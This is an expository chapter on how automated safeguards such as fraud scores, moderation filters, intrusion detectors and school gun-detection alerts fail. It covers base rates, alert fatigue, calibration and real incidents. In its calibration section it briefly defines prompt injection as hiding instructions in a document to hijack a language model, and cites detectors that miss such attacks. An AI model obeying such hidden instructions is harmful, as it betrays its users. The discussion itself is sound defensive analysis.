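# When automated monitoring, filtering and security systems make risks worse

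## What an automated safeguard does, and three ways it can do harm

An automated safeguard is a computer system that watches for some harm and acts, or alerts a person, when an item looks suspect. Examples include spam filters, card-fraud detectors, virus scanners, the moderation systems of social networks, and the filters that AI companies put around their models to catch requests for help with crimes. These systems exist because of volume. Users of Facebook and Instagram post hundreds of billions of items in a single quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and Meta, which owns both networks, could never hire enough people to read them all. A flag is the mark a system gives to an item, a person or an event to show that it is suspect.

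Some safeguards follow fixed rules that a person wrote. Volunteer moderators on the discussion site Reddit, for example, use a tool called AutoModerator to remove comments that contain a listed word. Other safeguards are models that engineers train on past examples of harmful and harmless cases, and the training determines how much each piece of evidence counts. Rescorla (2026) writes in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that rule-based software mostly behaves as its programmers expect in normal use, but nobody can reliably predict what a trained model will do with a new input, even one very close to its training examples. A fixed rule can still do harm even when its behavior is predictable. For example, a rule that blocks any account posting fifty times an hour will block a fire department on the day of a fire. Many products combine rules and trained models.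 The payments company Stripe gives card payments a learned fraud score and also lets merchants add their own rules. One example in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* sends every prepaid-card payment above 1,000 dollars to a person for review.

### From signal to appeal

Safeguards of both kinds go through roughly the same five stages: signal, score, threshold, action, and review or appeal. For example, a student in a dormitory might try to buy a concert ticket the minute sales open, and the seller might use Radar, Stripe's machine-learning fraud detector.

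An automated safeguard relies on signals, which can be misleading. Radar's model draws on hundreds of risk factors. Stripe's *Supported attributes* lists the ones that merchants can use in their own rules, including the number of different cards seen at one email or IP address in the past hour, day or week. A thief testing stolen card numbers produces a high count, but so do three hundred students who share a dormitory's internet connection and all try to buy tickets to the same event. The students' count is accurate, but it doesn't indicate fraud as a high count usually would. People can also manufacture signals. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, describes trolls who mass-reported TikTok videos by minority creators, because enough reports can trigger an automatic removal whether or not the video breaks a rule.

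The score combines the signals into one number. Radar's runs from 0 to 99, and the student's payment gets a 92. Reddit appears to score comments in a similar way. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) includes a sample log line for a removed comment that had four user reports and a spam score of about 0.73, from an account less than an hour and a half old. These scores depend on new cases resembling past ones, and in unusual conditions they can stop meaning what they used to. They can also be wrong in ordinary conditions. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a false health headline, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near-identical image in which two changed words make the headline true. A person can see at a glance which versions are false, but a model that works by resemblance may well allow the screenshot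 and delete the true version.

The next part is the threshold, the score above which the safeguard acts. Radar's defaults are 65 for "elevated" risk and 75 for "high" risk, and merchants can change them. Merchants have to choose between blocking more harmless payments with a lower threshold and letting more fraud through with a higher one. A threshold that suits an ordinary day may be badly wrong for the morning of a ticket sale.

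With a score of 92, the payment is blocked before it reaches the card network. At 68 it would have gone through, though on some plans it would also have entered the seller's manual review queue. Meta also separates prediction from action. One model estimates whether a post breaks a rule, and a separate system decides whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to a human reviewer. A reasonable estimate can therefore still lead to an unreasonable penalty. Hoffmann notes that penalties on TikTok also grow with the number of flags against a creator, even when a review has cleared the videos.

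Human review is the last stage, and it comes too late for the student because the concert has sold out. The seller recognises the customer and adds the card to an allow list, which stops future blocks but, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, does not retry the payment. Prompt review can also fail, because reviewers rely on the software they are supposed to check. Hoffmann gives the example of the testing organisation ETS, which used voice-recognition software to detect hired stand-ins in recordings of an English test that immigrants to Britain had to pass. The software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Two members of staff had to agree before ETS declared a result invalid, and such a high rate should have made them doubt the software, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. The British government cancelled visas because of these results.

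### The four outcomes

Every case a safeguard checks is either harmful or harmless, and the safeguard either flags it or doesn't. Suppose a filter checks 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 (hits) | 200 (misses) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 80 (false alarms) | 98,920 (correct passes) | 99,000 |
| Total | 880 | 99,120 | 100,000 |

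A false alarm is also called a false positive, and a miss is called a false negative. The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly harmful, here 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that are flagged, here 80 in 99,000, or about 0.08%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 800 in 880, or about 91%. Precision depends on the base rate as well as the quality of the detector, and it can fall sharply when the harm is rare.

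The numbers are invented, but they fit what Meta publishes. For the third quarter of 2025, Meta reported that it had removed less than 1% of content, and less than 0.1% by mistake, with a precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision in mid-2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Roughly one removal in eleven is then a mistake, while fewer than one post in a thousand is removed by mistake. Both rates count the same mistakes, the first as a share of removals and the second as a share of all posts, so a company and its critics can each cite the one that suits them. Neither rate counts misses, such as the 200 in the example.

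A quarterly average can also hide a few very bad days. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled false positives for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025. In the table, doubling the false alarms from 80 to 160 would cut precision from 91% to 83%. If that lasted three days out of ninety-two, anyone with an urgent post on those days would have faced a system with 83% precision, but precision for the quarter would fall by only about 0.25 percentage points.

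Such a table is hard to fill in because somebody has to know which cases were really harmful. A blocked payment never leads to a customer's complaint of fraud, so blocking it removes evidence of whether the block was right. To measure its models, Stripe alters the reported score on a small subset of payments, which partly addresses this problem. At Meta, a change in how reviewers were trained changed the published estimates of how much nudity and violence was on its platforms.

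Lowering the threshold moves cases leftward in both rows. The filter might then catch 900 of the harmful posts and flag 400 harmless ones, for a precision of 69%. A safeguard that breaks can fail closed, blocking everything, which here would mean no misses and 99,000 false alarms. It can also fail open and let everything through, with 1,000 misses and no false alarms. In an example of failing open from Radar's documentation, an error stops the risk evaluation and the sample payment goes through with the note "Something went wrong while evaluating this payment."

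Which way of failing is better depends on what the system is for. The glossary of the US standards institute NIST defines a *fail secure* system as one that stays in a secure state when something fails, though the failure may still do damage. It defines a *fail safe* system as one that prevents damage to life and property when something fails, though the failure may still compromise security. A bank vault should fail secure, and a fire exit should fail safe.

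### Misses, collateral harm and backfire

A miss has about the same result as having no safeguard, so the harmful post stays up or the fraudulent payment clears. Collateral harm is damage that the safeguard does to harmless people or activity, like the student's lost ticket. A safeguard backfires when it makes the harm it was meant to reduce greater than it would have been without the safeguard.

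Let *H* be the expected amount of the targeted harm. The safeguard backfires if *H*(with it) is greater than *H*(with nothing). A separate test compares *H*(with it) to *H*(with the best available alternative), and a safeguard can fail this test even if it easily passes the first. *H* doesn't include collateral harm, which must be counted separately because a safeguard may reduce the targeted harm and still do more harm than good overall.

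A hypothetical smoke alarm that locks the doors whenever it sounds can illustrate all three kinds of harm. Suppose that across a thousand fires, ten people would die with no alarm, four with an ordinary alarm and thirteen with the locking one. The locking alarm backfires because it is meant to prevent deaths by fire but causes three more than having no alarm. If the thirteen deaths were seven instead, it would no longer backfire, and its maker could truthfully advertise that it saves three lives, but it would still kill three people whom an ordinary alarm would have saved. If burnt toast sets it off and somebody locked inside misses a train, that is collateral harm. This alarm blocks exits even when it works as designed, and US workplace rules prohibit a milder version. According to OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes*, exit doors must have no device or alarm that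 could restrict their emergency use if it fails.

The second case is a spam filter. A sheriff's office posts the same evacuation link to thirty neighbourhood groups within five minutes. Spammers post in the same way, so the filter deletes every copy, and people may die as a result. This is collateral harm because the filter was meant to reduce spam, and there is no more spam than before. Collateral harm can be far worse than a backfire. The classification also depends on the safeguard's aim, so someone has to write down that aim before anyone counts the results. If the same software were meant to protect people from false information in emergencies, and rumours spread in place of the deleted notice, the same deletion might count as a backfire.

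Something close to this happened in 2024. The Washington Post's *Facebook is blocking emergency warnings as wildfires roar through West* collected more than 40 examples of Facebook removing emergency posts, during at least 20 fires since that June and one hurricane. The notices nearly always cited the rule against spam. In Ukiah, California, Danilla Sands, who runs an emergency group of 37,000 members, lost her first post about a fast-moving fire, and 35 minutes had passed before a replacement stayed up. A Red Cross manager and about ten others said that they had contested such decisions and never heard back, and the manager stopped sharing information in emergencies for fear of losing her page. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 796* attributes the removals to an AI moderation system. Facebook told the Post that it was investigating, so it remains unclear whether a learned model or a fixed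 rule about links caused them. By the definitions above, the removals were serious collateral harm, but nothing in the Post's account suggests that they increased spam.

Chua, Parkin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying Unintended Harms of Cybersecurity Countermeasures*, sort the side effects of security measures into seven categories. The category closest to backfiring is "amplification", in which a measure increases the behaviour it targets, as when an abuser becomes more violent on learning that a victim is trying to cut contact. Other categories can make a safeguard backfire indirectly, for example when people grow careless because they trust a filter, or when criminals move to hosts that are harder to shut down. Wolff (2016), in *Perverse Effects in Defense of Computer Systems*, adds that a defence can create a new vulnerability in the system it protects. Chua and colleagues offer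 a checklist of possible harms but do not measure how often they occur.

Chua and colleagues mention that removing only some misinformation can lend credibility to whatever stays up. A rough calculation suggests that this effect would have to be large for a filter to increase the total number of readers misled. Suppose each of the 1,000 harmful posts in the table would mislead ten readers if there were no filter, 10,000 in all. The filter leaves 200 posts up, so each of those would have to mislead more than fifty readers, over five times as many as before, for the total to rise. That could happen, but a few anecdotes about gullible readers wouldn't be enough to show it.

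### What "under pressure" means

A safeguard is under pressure when it faces conditions that its builders did not tune it for. The five that matter most are a surge in volume, unfamiliar content, reduced staff, a rapid change of rules, and an opponent who adapts.

A surge distorts the signals, as in the dormitory, and lengthens the queue for human review. Meta (2024) orders that queue by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. None of these criteria measures the damage a wrongful removal would do. Learned systems have particular trouble with novel content. Meta says its models become accurate after thousands of human decisions, which don't yet exist on the first day of a new kind of event.

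The effect of cutting staff is more disputed. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, reports that by June 2026 language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers, while some employees have warned that the change is going too fast. Both could be right, since the models could make fewer errors on average while the errors that remain are less likely to be caught. People still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, York and McSherry (2020), in *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, called for similar safeguards on automation in general.

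Fixed rules and learned models go wrong in different ways when policy changes quickly. An engineer can edit a fixed rule in minutes, and a mistake in the edit takes effect just as fast. A learned model needs retraining, which Meta calls gradual, so it keeps enforcing the old policy for a while.

An opponent differs from the other four conditions because it actively looks for weak spots. Rescorla points out that attackers can design inputs to cause a model's mistakes. An error rate measured on last month's cases is then a poor guide to next month's. Even public advice can help attackers. Chua and colleagues note that a guide to spotting dating fraud also shows fraudsters what to hide.

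It can be hard to tell from outside which condition applied. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of its national day of action. A Meta spokesman first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, which would make the condition a surge. According to Wallace, the spokesman said the next day that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts, which sounds more like a defence against an opponent.

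## False alarms when real threats are rare

The post filter in the earlier table reached a precision of 91% partly because harmful posts were fairly common, at one in a hundred. Many safeguards look for something much rarer, such as a break-in on a company's network or a gun at a school. In those cases, even a detector that is very accurate by most standards will raise mostly false alarms. This follows from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that relates the share of harmful cases that are flagged to the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

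Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate (the share of harmful cases that the safeguard flags) and *f* for the false-positive rate. Pick a case at random. The chance that it is both harmful and flagged is *b* × *d*, and the chance that it is harmless and flagged anyway is (1 − *b*) × *f*. Every flag is one or the other, so the share of flags that are correct is

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

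Suppose a security system checks a million events a day on a company network, such as logins and file transfers. A hundred of them are malicious, so *b* is 1 in 10,000. The system flags 99% of the malicious events and 1% of the harmless ones, which gives 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Precision is 99 in 10,098, or just under 1%. The maker could truthfully advertise the system as 99% accurate even though about 99 of every 100 alarms are false.

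A flag from this system raises the chance that an event is malicious from 0.01% to about 1%. Before the flag, the odds are 1 to 9,999, and the flag multiplies them by *d*/*f*, here 99. For an alarm to be right half the time, *d*/*f* would have to be 9,999, which means a false-positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower than the one assumed. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one true alarm a day, while halving the false-positive rate would remove about five thousand false ones.

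Suppose the engineers do get the false-positive rate down to 0.01%. On Friday the system raises 99 true alarms and 100 false ones, and the security team, which can check 200 a day, just keeps up. Over the weekend the company replaces everyone's laptop, so on Monday thousands of people log in from unfamiliar machines. The false-positive rate triples to 0.03%, which means 300 false alarms, and precision drops from 50% to 25%. The detector still flags as many attacks as it did on Friday, but the team can check only 200 of the 399 alarms. If it takes them in no particular order, it reaches only about 50 of the 99 real ones that day.

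### Axelsson's argument and its assumptions

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the best-known statement of this problem in computer security. The base-rate fallacy means ignoring how rare something is when judging what a positive test means. The paper introduces it with a medical example that has the same numbers as the network above. The test is right 99% of the time and the disease affects one person in 10,000, so a patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

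He then imagines a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. The machines write a million log records a day. There are two intrusions a day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so 20 records in a million are evidence of an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-positive rate, 58% of alarms are real. If the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson groups the records in tens, which gives about a hundred false alarms a day, few enough for one diligent person to check. He worries that the officer would stop checking them after learning that they are nearly always wrong.

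Axelsson compared this requirement with the test results published by that time. The anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high in most of the tests he plotted. Some signature-based detectors, which match activity against descriptions of known attacks, came close to the target. But he distrusted some of the favourable results. In tests run for DARPA, the US military's research agency, the attacks varied between training and testing, but the harmless background traffic apparently did not. Such tests don't show how a detector responds to harmless changes in traffic, such as those caused by new laptops, so the measured false-positive rate may hold only for ordinary days.

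Axelsson called his starting probabilities subjective, and they depend heavily on what counts as an intrusion. Automated probes constantly reach most internet-connected machines, and counting each one would raise the base rate considerably, though security teams mainly care about the few that succeed. He also predicted that faster computers would produce more log data without a matching increase in attacks, and he seems to have been right. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. Precision there was therefore about one in 10,000 alerts, far below the 2% at which Axelsson expected people to stop caring about alarms. The measurement comes from a single site and would not include attacks that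 nobody recognised.

There are now too many alerts for one officer with other duties to check. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, collected 15,060 alerts in one week from a company's network, including those from an attack they simulated. Six fixed rules in Falco, one of several security systems the company runs, produced all of them. If each alert took five minutes to check, which is a guess, the work would require 22 people on eight-hour shifts every day of the week.

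The weakest assumption is that each intrusion is a single event that can be judged alone. Axelsson acknowledged that he had "somewhat skirted the issue". Real attackers usually do several things, each of which may trip a different alarm, and the combined evidence can be very strong. If all 10,098 alarms in the million-event example went to a second detector that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently, it would pass 98 of the true alarms and 100 of the false ones, raising precision from 1% to nearly 50%. Two detectors that look at the same data rarely make independent mistakes, so the real gain is smaller.

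Risk-based alerting is a practical version of this idea. It uses no training data. Experts write rules that raise an alert's score when, for example, several different detection rules have fired on the same machine within a short time. The reasoning is that a harmless change, such as a misconfigured server, tends to set off one rule repeatedly, while an attack in several steps sets off many. Some security teams have reported large gains. One reported a rise from 7% to 33% in what appears to be the share of alerts that were real. Uetz and colleagues regard such reports as anecdotal and tested the method on eight sets of alerts, most of them from test networks with staged attacks. They measured how often a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, which would be 50% if the ranking were random. Sorting alerts by the severity level attached to each rule gave an average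 of 72%, and the best combination of risk rules gave 92%.

That is a big improvement, but the base rate limits its value. At 92%, the average real alert still ranks below 8% of the false ones. If one alert in 10,000 is real, as at the site that Ndichu and colleagues cite, an analyst working down the ranked list would check about 800 false alerts before reaching a typical real one. The analyst would check about 2,800 if the alerts were sorted by severity and about 5,000 if they were unsorted. Axelsson's argument therefore still holds, in a weaker form. Ranking means analysts have several times fewer false alarms to check, but where attacks are rare enough they still have many.

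### What false alarms do to the people who read them

Axelsson's conclusion depends on arithmetic and on a claim about how people respond to false alarms. He assumed that a security officer could tolerate about half of all alarms being false, and thought even this was optimistic, because most operators would have lost faith in the device. This loss of faith is often called the "cry wolf" effect. Axelsson found no experiments on it in intrusion detection, so he relied on research from the control rooms of power stations, paper mills and ships. He also cites security lore from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to hearing it go off for no reason.

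The evidence from security operations centres, where analysts review a company's alerts, is still mostly testimony. Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue with three quantities that could in principle be measured: the share of harmless alerts that analysts wrongly judge malicious, the share of alerts that nobody decides on, and the drop in an analyst's accuracy during a shift. But their evidence that sustained false alarms make decisions worse comes from practitioners' reports and a qualitative study of what analysts perceive. Such testimony makes the effect believable but isn't enough to estimate its size, such as how many more real attacks an analyst would overlook if the share of alerts that were real fell from 10% to 1%.

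Responses can slow down without any psychological cause, because alarms pile up. On the Monday with the new laptops, 199 alarms are still waiting at the end of the day, and the next day's alarms will either wait behind them or be handled first.

Analysts also cope by changing the system. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression, which means silencing a whole class of alerts, and skimming by severity. Suppose the nightly backup keeps setting off a rule about large file transfers, and an analyst adds an exception for the backup server. The false alarms stop, but so does any warning about an intruder who copies files out through that server. Few people have a reason to remove an exception that causes no trouble. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exceptions accumulate and persist in the repositories where detection rules are kept. Each one prevents some false alarms but may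 cause the system to miss real threats, and probably nobody tracks the combined risk.

People can also make the opposite error and trust the machine too much. Staff at the testing organisation ETS, for example, confirmed more than half of an implausible number of fraud flags. Ndichu and colleagues describe analysts who rely too heavily on the severity scores their tools produce. The results of Uetz and colleagues suggest that this is risky. Sorting by severity did well on some sets of alerts, but the standard deviation was 21 percentage points around an average of 72%, so on some networks the scores may be hardly better than chance.

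A lack of alarms can also mislead, because it is almost no evidence that a detector works. In the million-event example, an event that raises no alarm is harmless more than 99.99% of the time, but almost all events are harmless, so the figure would still be 99.99% with the detector switched off. Axelsson calls this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. A detector that catches some attacks can still leave a company less safe than before if days without alarms persuade managers to cut other precautions.

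### The alert at Kenwood High School

The same alarm can meet with both disbelief and too much trust, as happened in Baltimore County, Maryland, on October 20, 2025. Taki Allen, 16, was outside Kenwood High School after football practice, eating Doritos and waiting with friends for a ride home. Gun Detect, Omnilert's AI software that looks for firearms in video, was connected to the school's cameras and flagged him.

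Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, gives a timeline. The alert went out for review at 7:04 p.m. Between 7:05 and 7:06 three people reviewed and cancelled it: the school system's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager, and a state "safe schools facilitator" with the county police. Under the district's procedure, the cancellation should have ended the response. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct, and at 7:23 the first police arrived in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". They handcuffed and searched Allen, as Tsui and Sottile reported in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*.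 He later said that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal reported an alert that colleagues had cancelled eleven minutes earlier, and The Baltimore Banner quotes the findings. The notification went to five people in the school system and ten in the police department. Principals are meant to treat it only as information. This principal opened the text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Investigators found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation, which came as another text. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds. Officials told the investigators that principals had received training in person before the system went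 live, but could produce no attendance logs. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved.

Information was also lost at each step. Gun Detect had produced a guess about an object, and three people had judged that the guess was wrong, but the patrol officers received only a report of a person with a weapon.

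According to the inspector general's figures, staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's own monitoring staff review the software's flags first and had filtered out 96% of them. If the two figures cover the same period, fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's flags required a call to the police. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, Allen and three other students allege that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. Matthews points out that this goes too far. Some alerts that did not need police were not mistakes by the software, because they showed replica weapons or things that deserved a closer look.

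These figures are compatible with a detector that rarely errs. The press reports don't give the inspector general's exact count, but suppose staff received 5,000 alerts over two years. That is about seven a day from more than 7,000 cameras, so on a given day 99.9% of cameras raised no alert that reached the schools. Nearly all the alerts still involved no threat, because guns at schools are much rarer than alerts. The students also allege that the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present. If so, that figure was remarkably high for a type of alert that needed police less than 1% of the time, and anybody who took it at face value would have been frightened.

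The same arithmetic applies to human mistakes. If each of fifteen recipients has only a 1 in 100,000 chance per false alert of missing the cancellation and calling the police, then 5,000 false alerts create 75,000 opportunities for this mistake, and the chance of it happening at least once is slightly over one half. The inspector general recommended more training, which lowers each person's chance of a mistake, and a review of how many people receive alerts, since fewer recipients means fewer opportunities for error.

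Allen's family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found no evidence of it and noted that the software detects objects and does not use race as a factor. That doesn't entirely settle the question, because a system that isn't given a person's race can still make more mistakes about some people than others. Only a count of its errors would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which concerns the principal's decision rather than the software.

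By the definitions used so far, this was collateral harm. The system exists to protect students from shootings. That evening it did not weaken that protection, but it harmed teenagers who posed no threat. The classification is less certain than it was for Facebook's deleted fire warnings, though. If the aim is to keep students from being threatened with guns at school, then police officers' guns count too, and that evening the system caused what it was meant to prevent. Calling the whole system a backfire would require comparing the total danger it creates through armed responses with the total danger it removes, and there is little public evidence on either. A second alert, at Parkville High School that November, led officers to search the building and find no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database. Councilman Julian Jones said that the schools and the police had shown him cases in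 which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the joint statement describes none of them.

### When a mostly wrong alarm is worth having

The district's superintendent defended the system to reporters, as Government Technology recounts, and there is a serious argument on that side. A low precision is no reason by itself to switch an alarm off. Checking an alarm is worthwhile whenever

precision × loss prevented by acting on a true alarm > cost of checking

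If a safety officer takes a minute to check each picture, at a cost of one dollar to the district, and only one alert in a thousand shows a real gun, the district spends a thousand dollars of staff time for each gun it finds. Few parents would call that too much. An alarm that is usually wrong can still be worth having if checking it costs little and missing a real threat would be terrible. People already accept such alarms. Baltimore County's *Appeal Guidelines* for owners of ordinary alarm systems put the share of false activations at more than 98%. The county sends warnings and charges fees for false activations, so at least some of the cost falls on the owners, who can get the alarms fixed.

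False alarms matter more when armed police respond to them. At a precision of 1%, officers would confront ninety-nine harmless people or groups for every real gunman, and any of those encounters could end in a shooting. A sensible system therefore responds to a mostly wrong alarm with a low-risk check, and starts a dangerous response only if the check confirms the threat. Baltimore County's system was supposed to work this way, and the check produced the right result in about two minutes. But the raw alert had also gone to people outside the check, and one of them could start the police response without it.

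Some threats also allow time for a second look. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the dilemma Axelsson described, that acting on every signal is too costly but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Waiting may be reasonable after a slightly odd login, but when there is a possible gunman, people could die with each minute of delay. That risk is the best argument for sending alerts to many people at once.

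Even a quick check takes attention away from other alarms, which the inequality leaves out if it is applied to each alarm separately. A reader who has just dismissed two hundred alarms may check the next one less carefully. A security team that takes on ten alarms, each worth checking by itself, may find that it can't check all ten properly. Human backup can become overloaded in this way, because checking each alarm becomes more of a burden as the number of alarms grows.

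The loss prevented also depends on whether the system detects the gun. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, in which a 16-year-old girl died, has sued Omnilert and the company that installed its system there. Matthews reports the allegation that the system was running but failed to identify the gunman's pistol before he fired. No court has established this. If it is true, a lower detection threshold might have helped at Antioch, while sending even more false alerts to schools like Kenwood.

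The Kenwood students want damages and a court order. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's page on their case, *Omnilert*, the order would bar the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or anything comparable until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The county and its schools could meet these conditions without lowering the detector's false-positive rate.

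## Scores that lose their meaning in unusual conditions

The students suing over the Kenwood alert allege that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. That score is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of alerts with that score really show a gun. Calibrated scores let a company choose a threshold by weighing the harm of missing a threat against the effort of checking an alert. If a 5% chance of a real threat is enough to justify a check, the company can send every alert that scores 5% or higher to a reviewer. But scores that are calibrated on ordinary days can be badly wrong on unusual ones, and a reviewer can't tell this from the score alone.

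### How to measure calibration

A safeguard is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *p* between 0 and 1,

P(harmful | score = *p*) = *p*

In words, among all the cases with a score of *p*, the share that are truly harmful is *p*. Nobody can check this for every possible score, because few cases have exactly the same one. Researchers therefore sort cases into bins of similar scores and calculate the expected calibration error, or ECE:

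ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |*h*ₘ − *s*ₘ|

Here *N* is the number of cases, *n*ₘ is the number in bin *m*, *s*ₘ is their average score and *h*ₘ is the share of them that are truly harmful. The sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a filter has scored 1,000 posts:

| Score | Posts | Average score | Truly harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | 900 | 4% | 18 (2%) | 2 points |
| 33–67% | 60 | 50% | 18 (30%) | 20 points |
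| 67–100% | 40 | 90% | 24 (60%) | 30 points |

The ECE is 0.90 × 2 + 0.06 × 20 + 0.04 × 30 = 4.2 percentage points. Many studies use a slightly different version, in which the score is the system's confidence in its verdict (harmful or harmless) and *h* is the share of verdicts that are correct.

The filter's ECE is only 4.2%, but if it deletes the 40 posts in the top bin, 16 of those deletions are mistakes, where the scores implied about four. The ECE stays low because the 900 low-scoring posts dominate the average. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) reports a real example among detectors of prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a document to hijack a language model. One detector had an ECE of about 6% on a test set, but it gave the attacks in that set an average score of only about 9%. Misses affect the ECE less when the harm is rarer, and attacks made up only 60 of the 838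 documents, so even large errors on them could have little effect on the average.

Calibration is also different from accuracy. If half the posts in a collection are harmful, a filter that gives every post a score of 50% is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell harmful posts from harmless ones. A second filter that gives every harmful post 60% and every harmless post 40% classifies them all correctly with a threshold of 50%. Yet its ECE is 40%, because all of the posts scored at 60% are harmful and none of those scored at 40% are.

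### Three ways conditions can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to build and test a system and the data it now receives. The shift distorts scores differently depending on whether harm becomes more or less common, harmless cases start to look different, or people change what they count as harmful.

A change in how common harm is can be corrected with arithmetic. Suppose a filter's scores are calibrated when 1% of posts are harmful, and a post gets 80%. Before anyone looks at the post, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 99. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the contents of the post have multiplied the odds by 396. If the base rate rises to 5%, the starting odds are 1 to 19, and the same contents bring them to about 21 to 1, a probability of 95%. If the base rate falls to 0.2%, the starting odds are 1 to 499, and the probability is only 44%.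 In general, when the base rate moves from *b* to *b*′,

new odds = old odds × [*b*′ / (1 − *b*′)] / [*b* / (1 − *b*)]

A company that wants to delete only posts with at least an 80% chance of being harmful should therefore set its threshold at a score of about 43% in the bad week and about 95% in the quiet one. It may be hard to tell which kind of week it is. A riot brings more threats but also many harmless posts about the riot, so the base rate could rise or fall.

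This failure is easy to overlook because the filter still ranks posts as well as before. Its detection rate and false-positive rate stay the same at any threshold, so an engineer who watches only those two numbers will see nothing wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast classification models, describes a general pattern in which calibration gets worse faster than accuracy does.

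The formula applies only if harmful and harmless posts each look the way they used to, and often they don't. Suppose that in a normal week 100 card payments score around 80%, 80 of them fraudulent and 20 honest. Then honest customers change their habits, and ten times as many honest payments get that score. Now 80 out of 280 are fraudulent, or 29%. The overall rate of fraud may hardly have changed, so knowing it doesn't help. Somebody has to find out how honest payments now score. Criminals can change their habits too, and fraudulent payments may then get low scores and go through.

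Changes in the definition of harm can be the most abrupt. If an online marketplace bans the resale of face masks on Monday morning, an advertisement for resold masks that correctly scored 2% on Sunday now certainly breaks the rules. The advertisement is the same, so comparing Monday's advertisements with Sunday's would not reveal the problem.

### From photographs to content filters

Modern research on this subject began with image classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that large neural networks tended to be overconfident. One network with 110 layers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53% on a standard set of photographs in 100 categories. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw outputs by a single number before converting them to probabilities. For example, in a two-way classifier, a raw output of 4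 normally becomes a probability of 98%, but dividing it by 2 first gives 88%. This changes the network's confidence without changing its verdicts. Engineers choose the number that best fits labelled cases kept out of training. The correction cut the ECE to 1.26%. However, Guo and his coauthors assumed that the network would keep receiving the same kind of data.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) dropped that assumption by distorting test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. The median ECE across the distorted sets was 12.7% for a plain network and 4.9% with temperature scaling, but in the worst quarter of the sets the error with temperature scaling was still at least 18%. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks worked better, with a median of 3.7% and an error of at least 11% in the worst quarter.

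They also tested models that predict clicks on online advertisements, a task probably closer to fraud detection than classifying photographs is. When they randomly replaced some of the data, temperature scaling, which had tuned the scores to ordinary conditions, made the scores slightly worse. The median ECE was 11.3% with temperature scaling and 9.7% with no correction.

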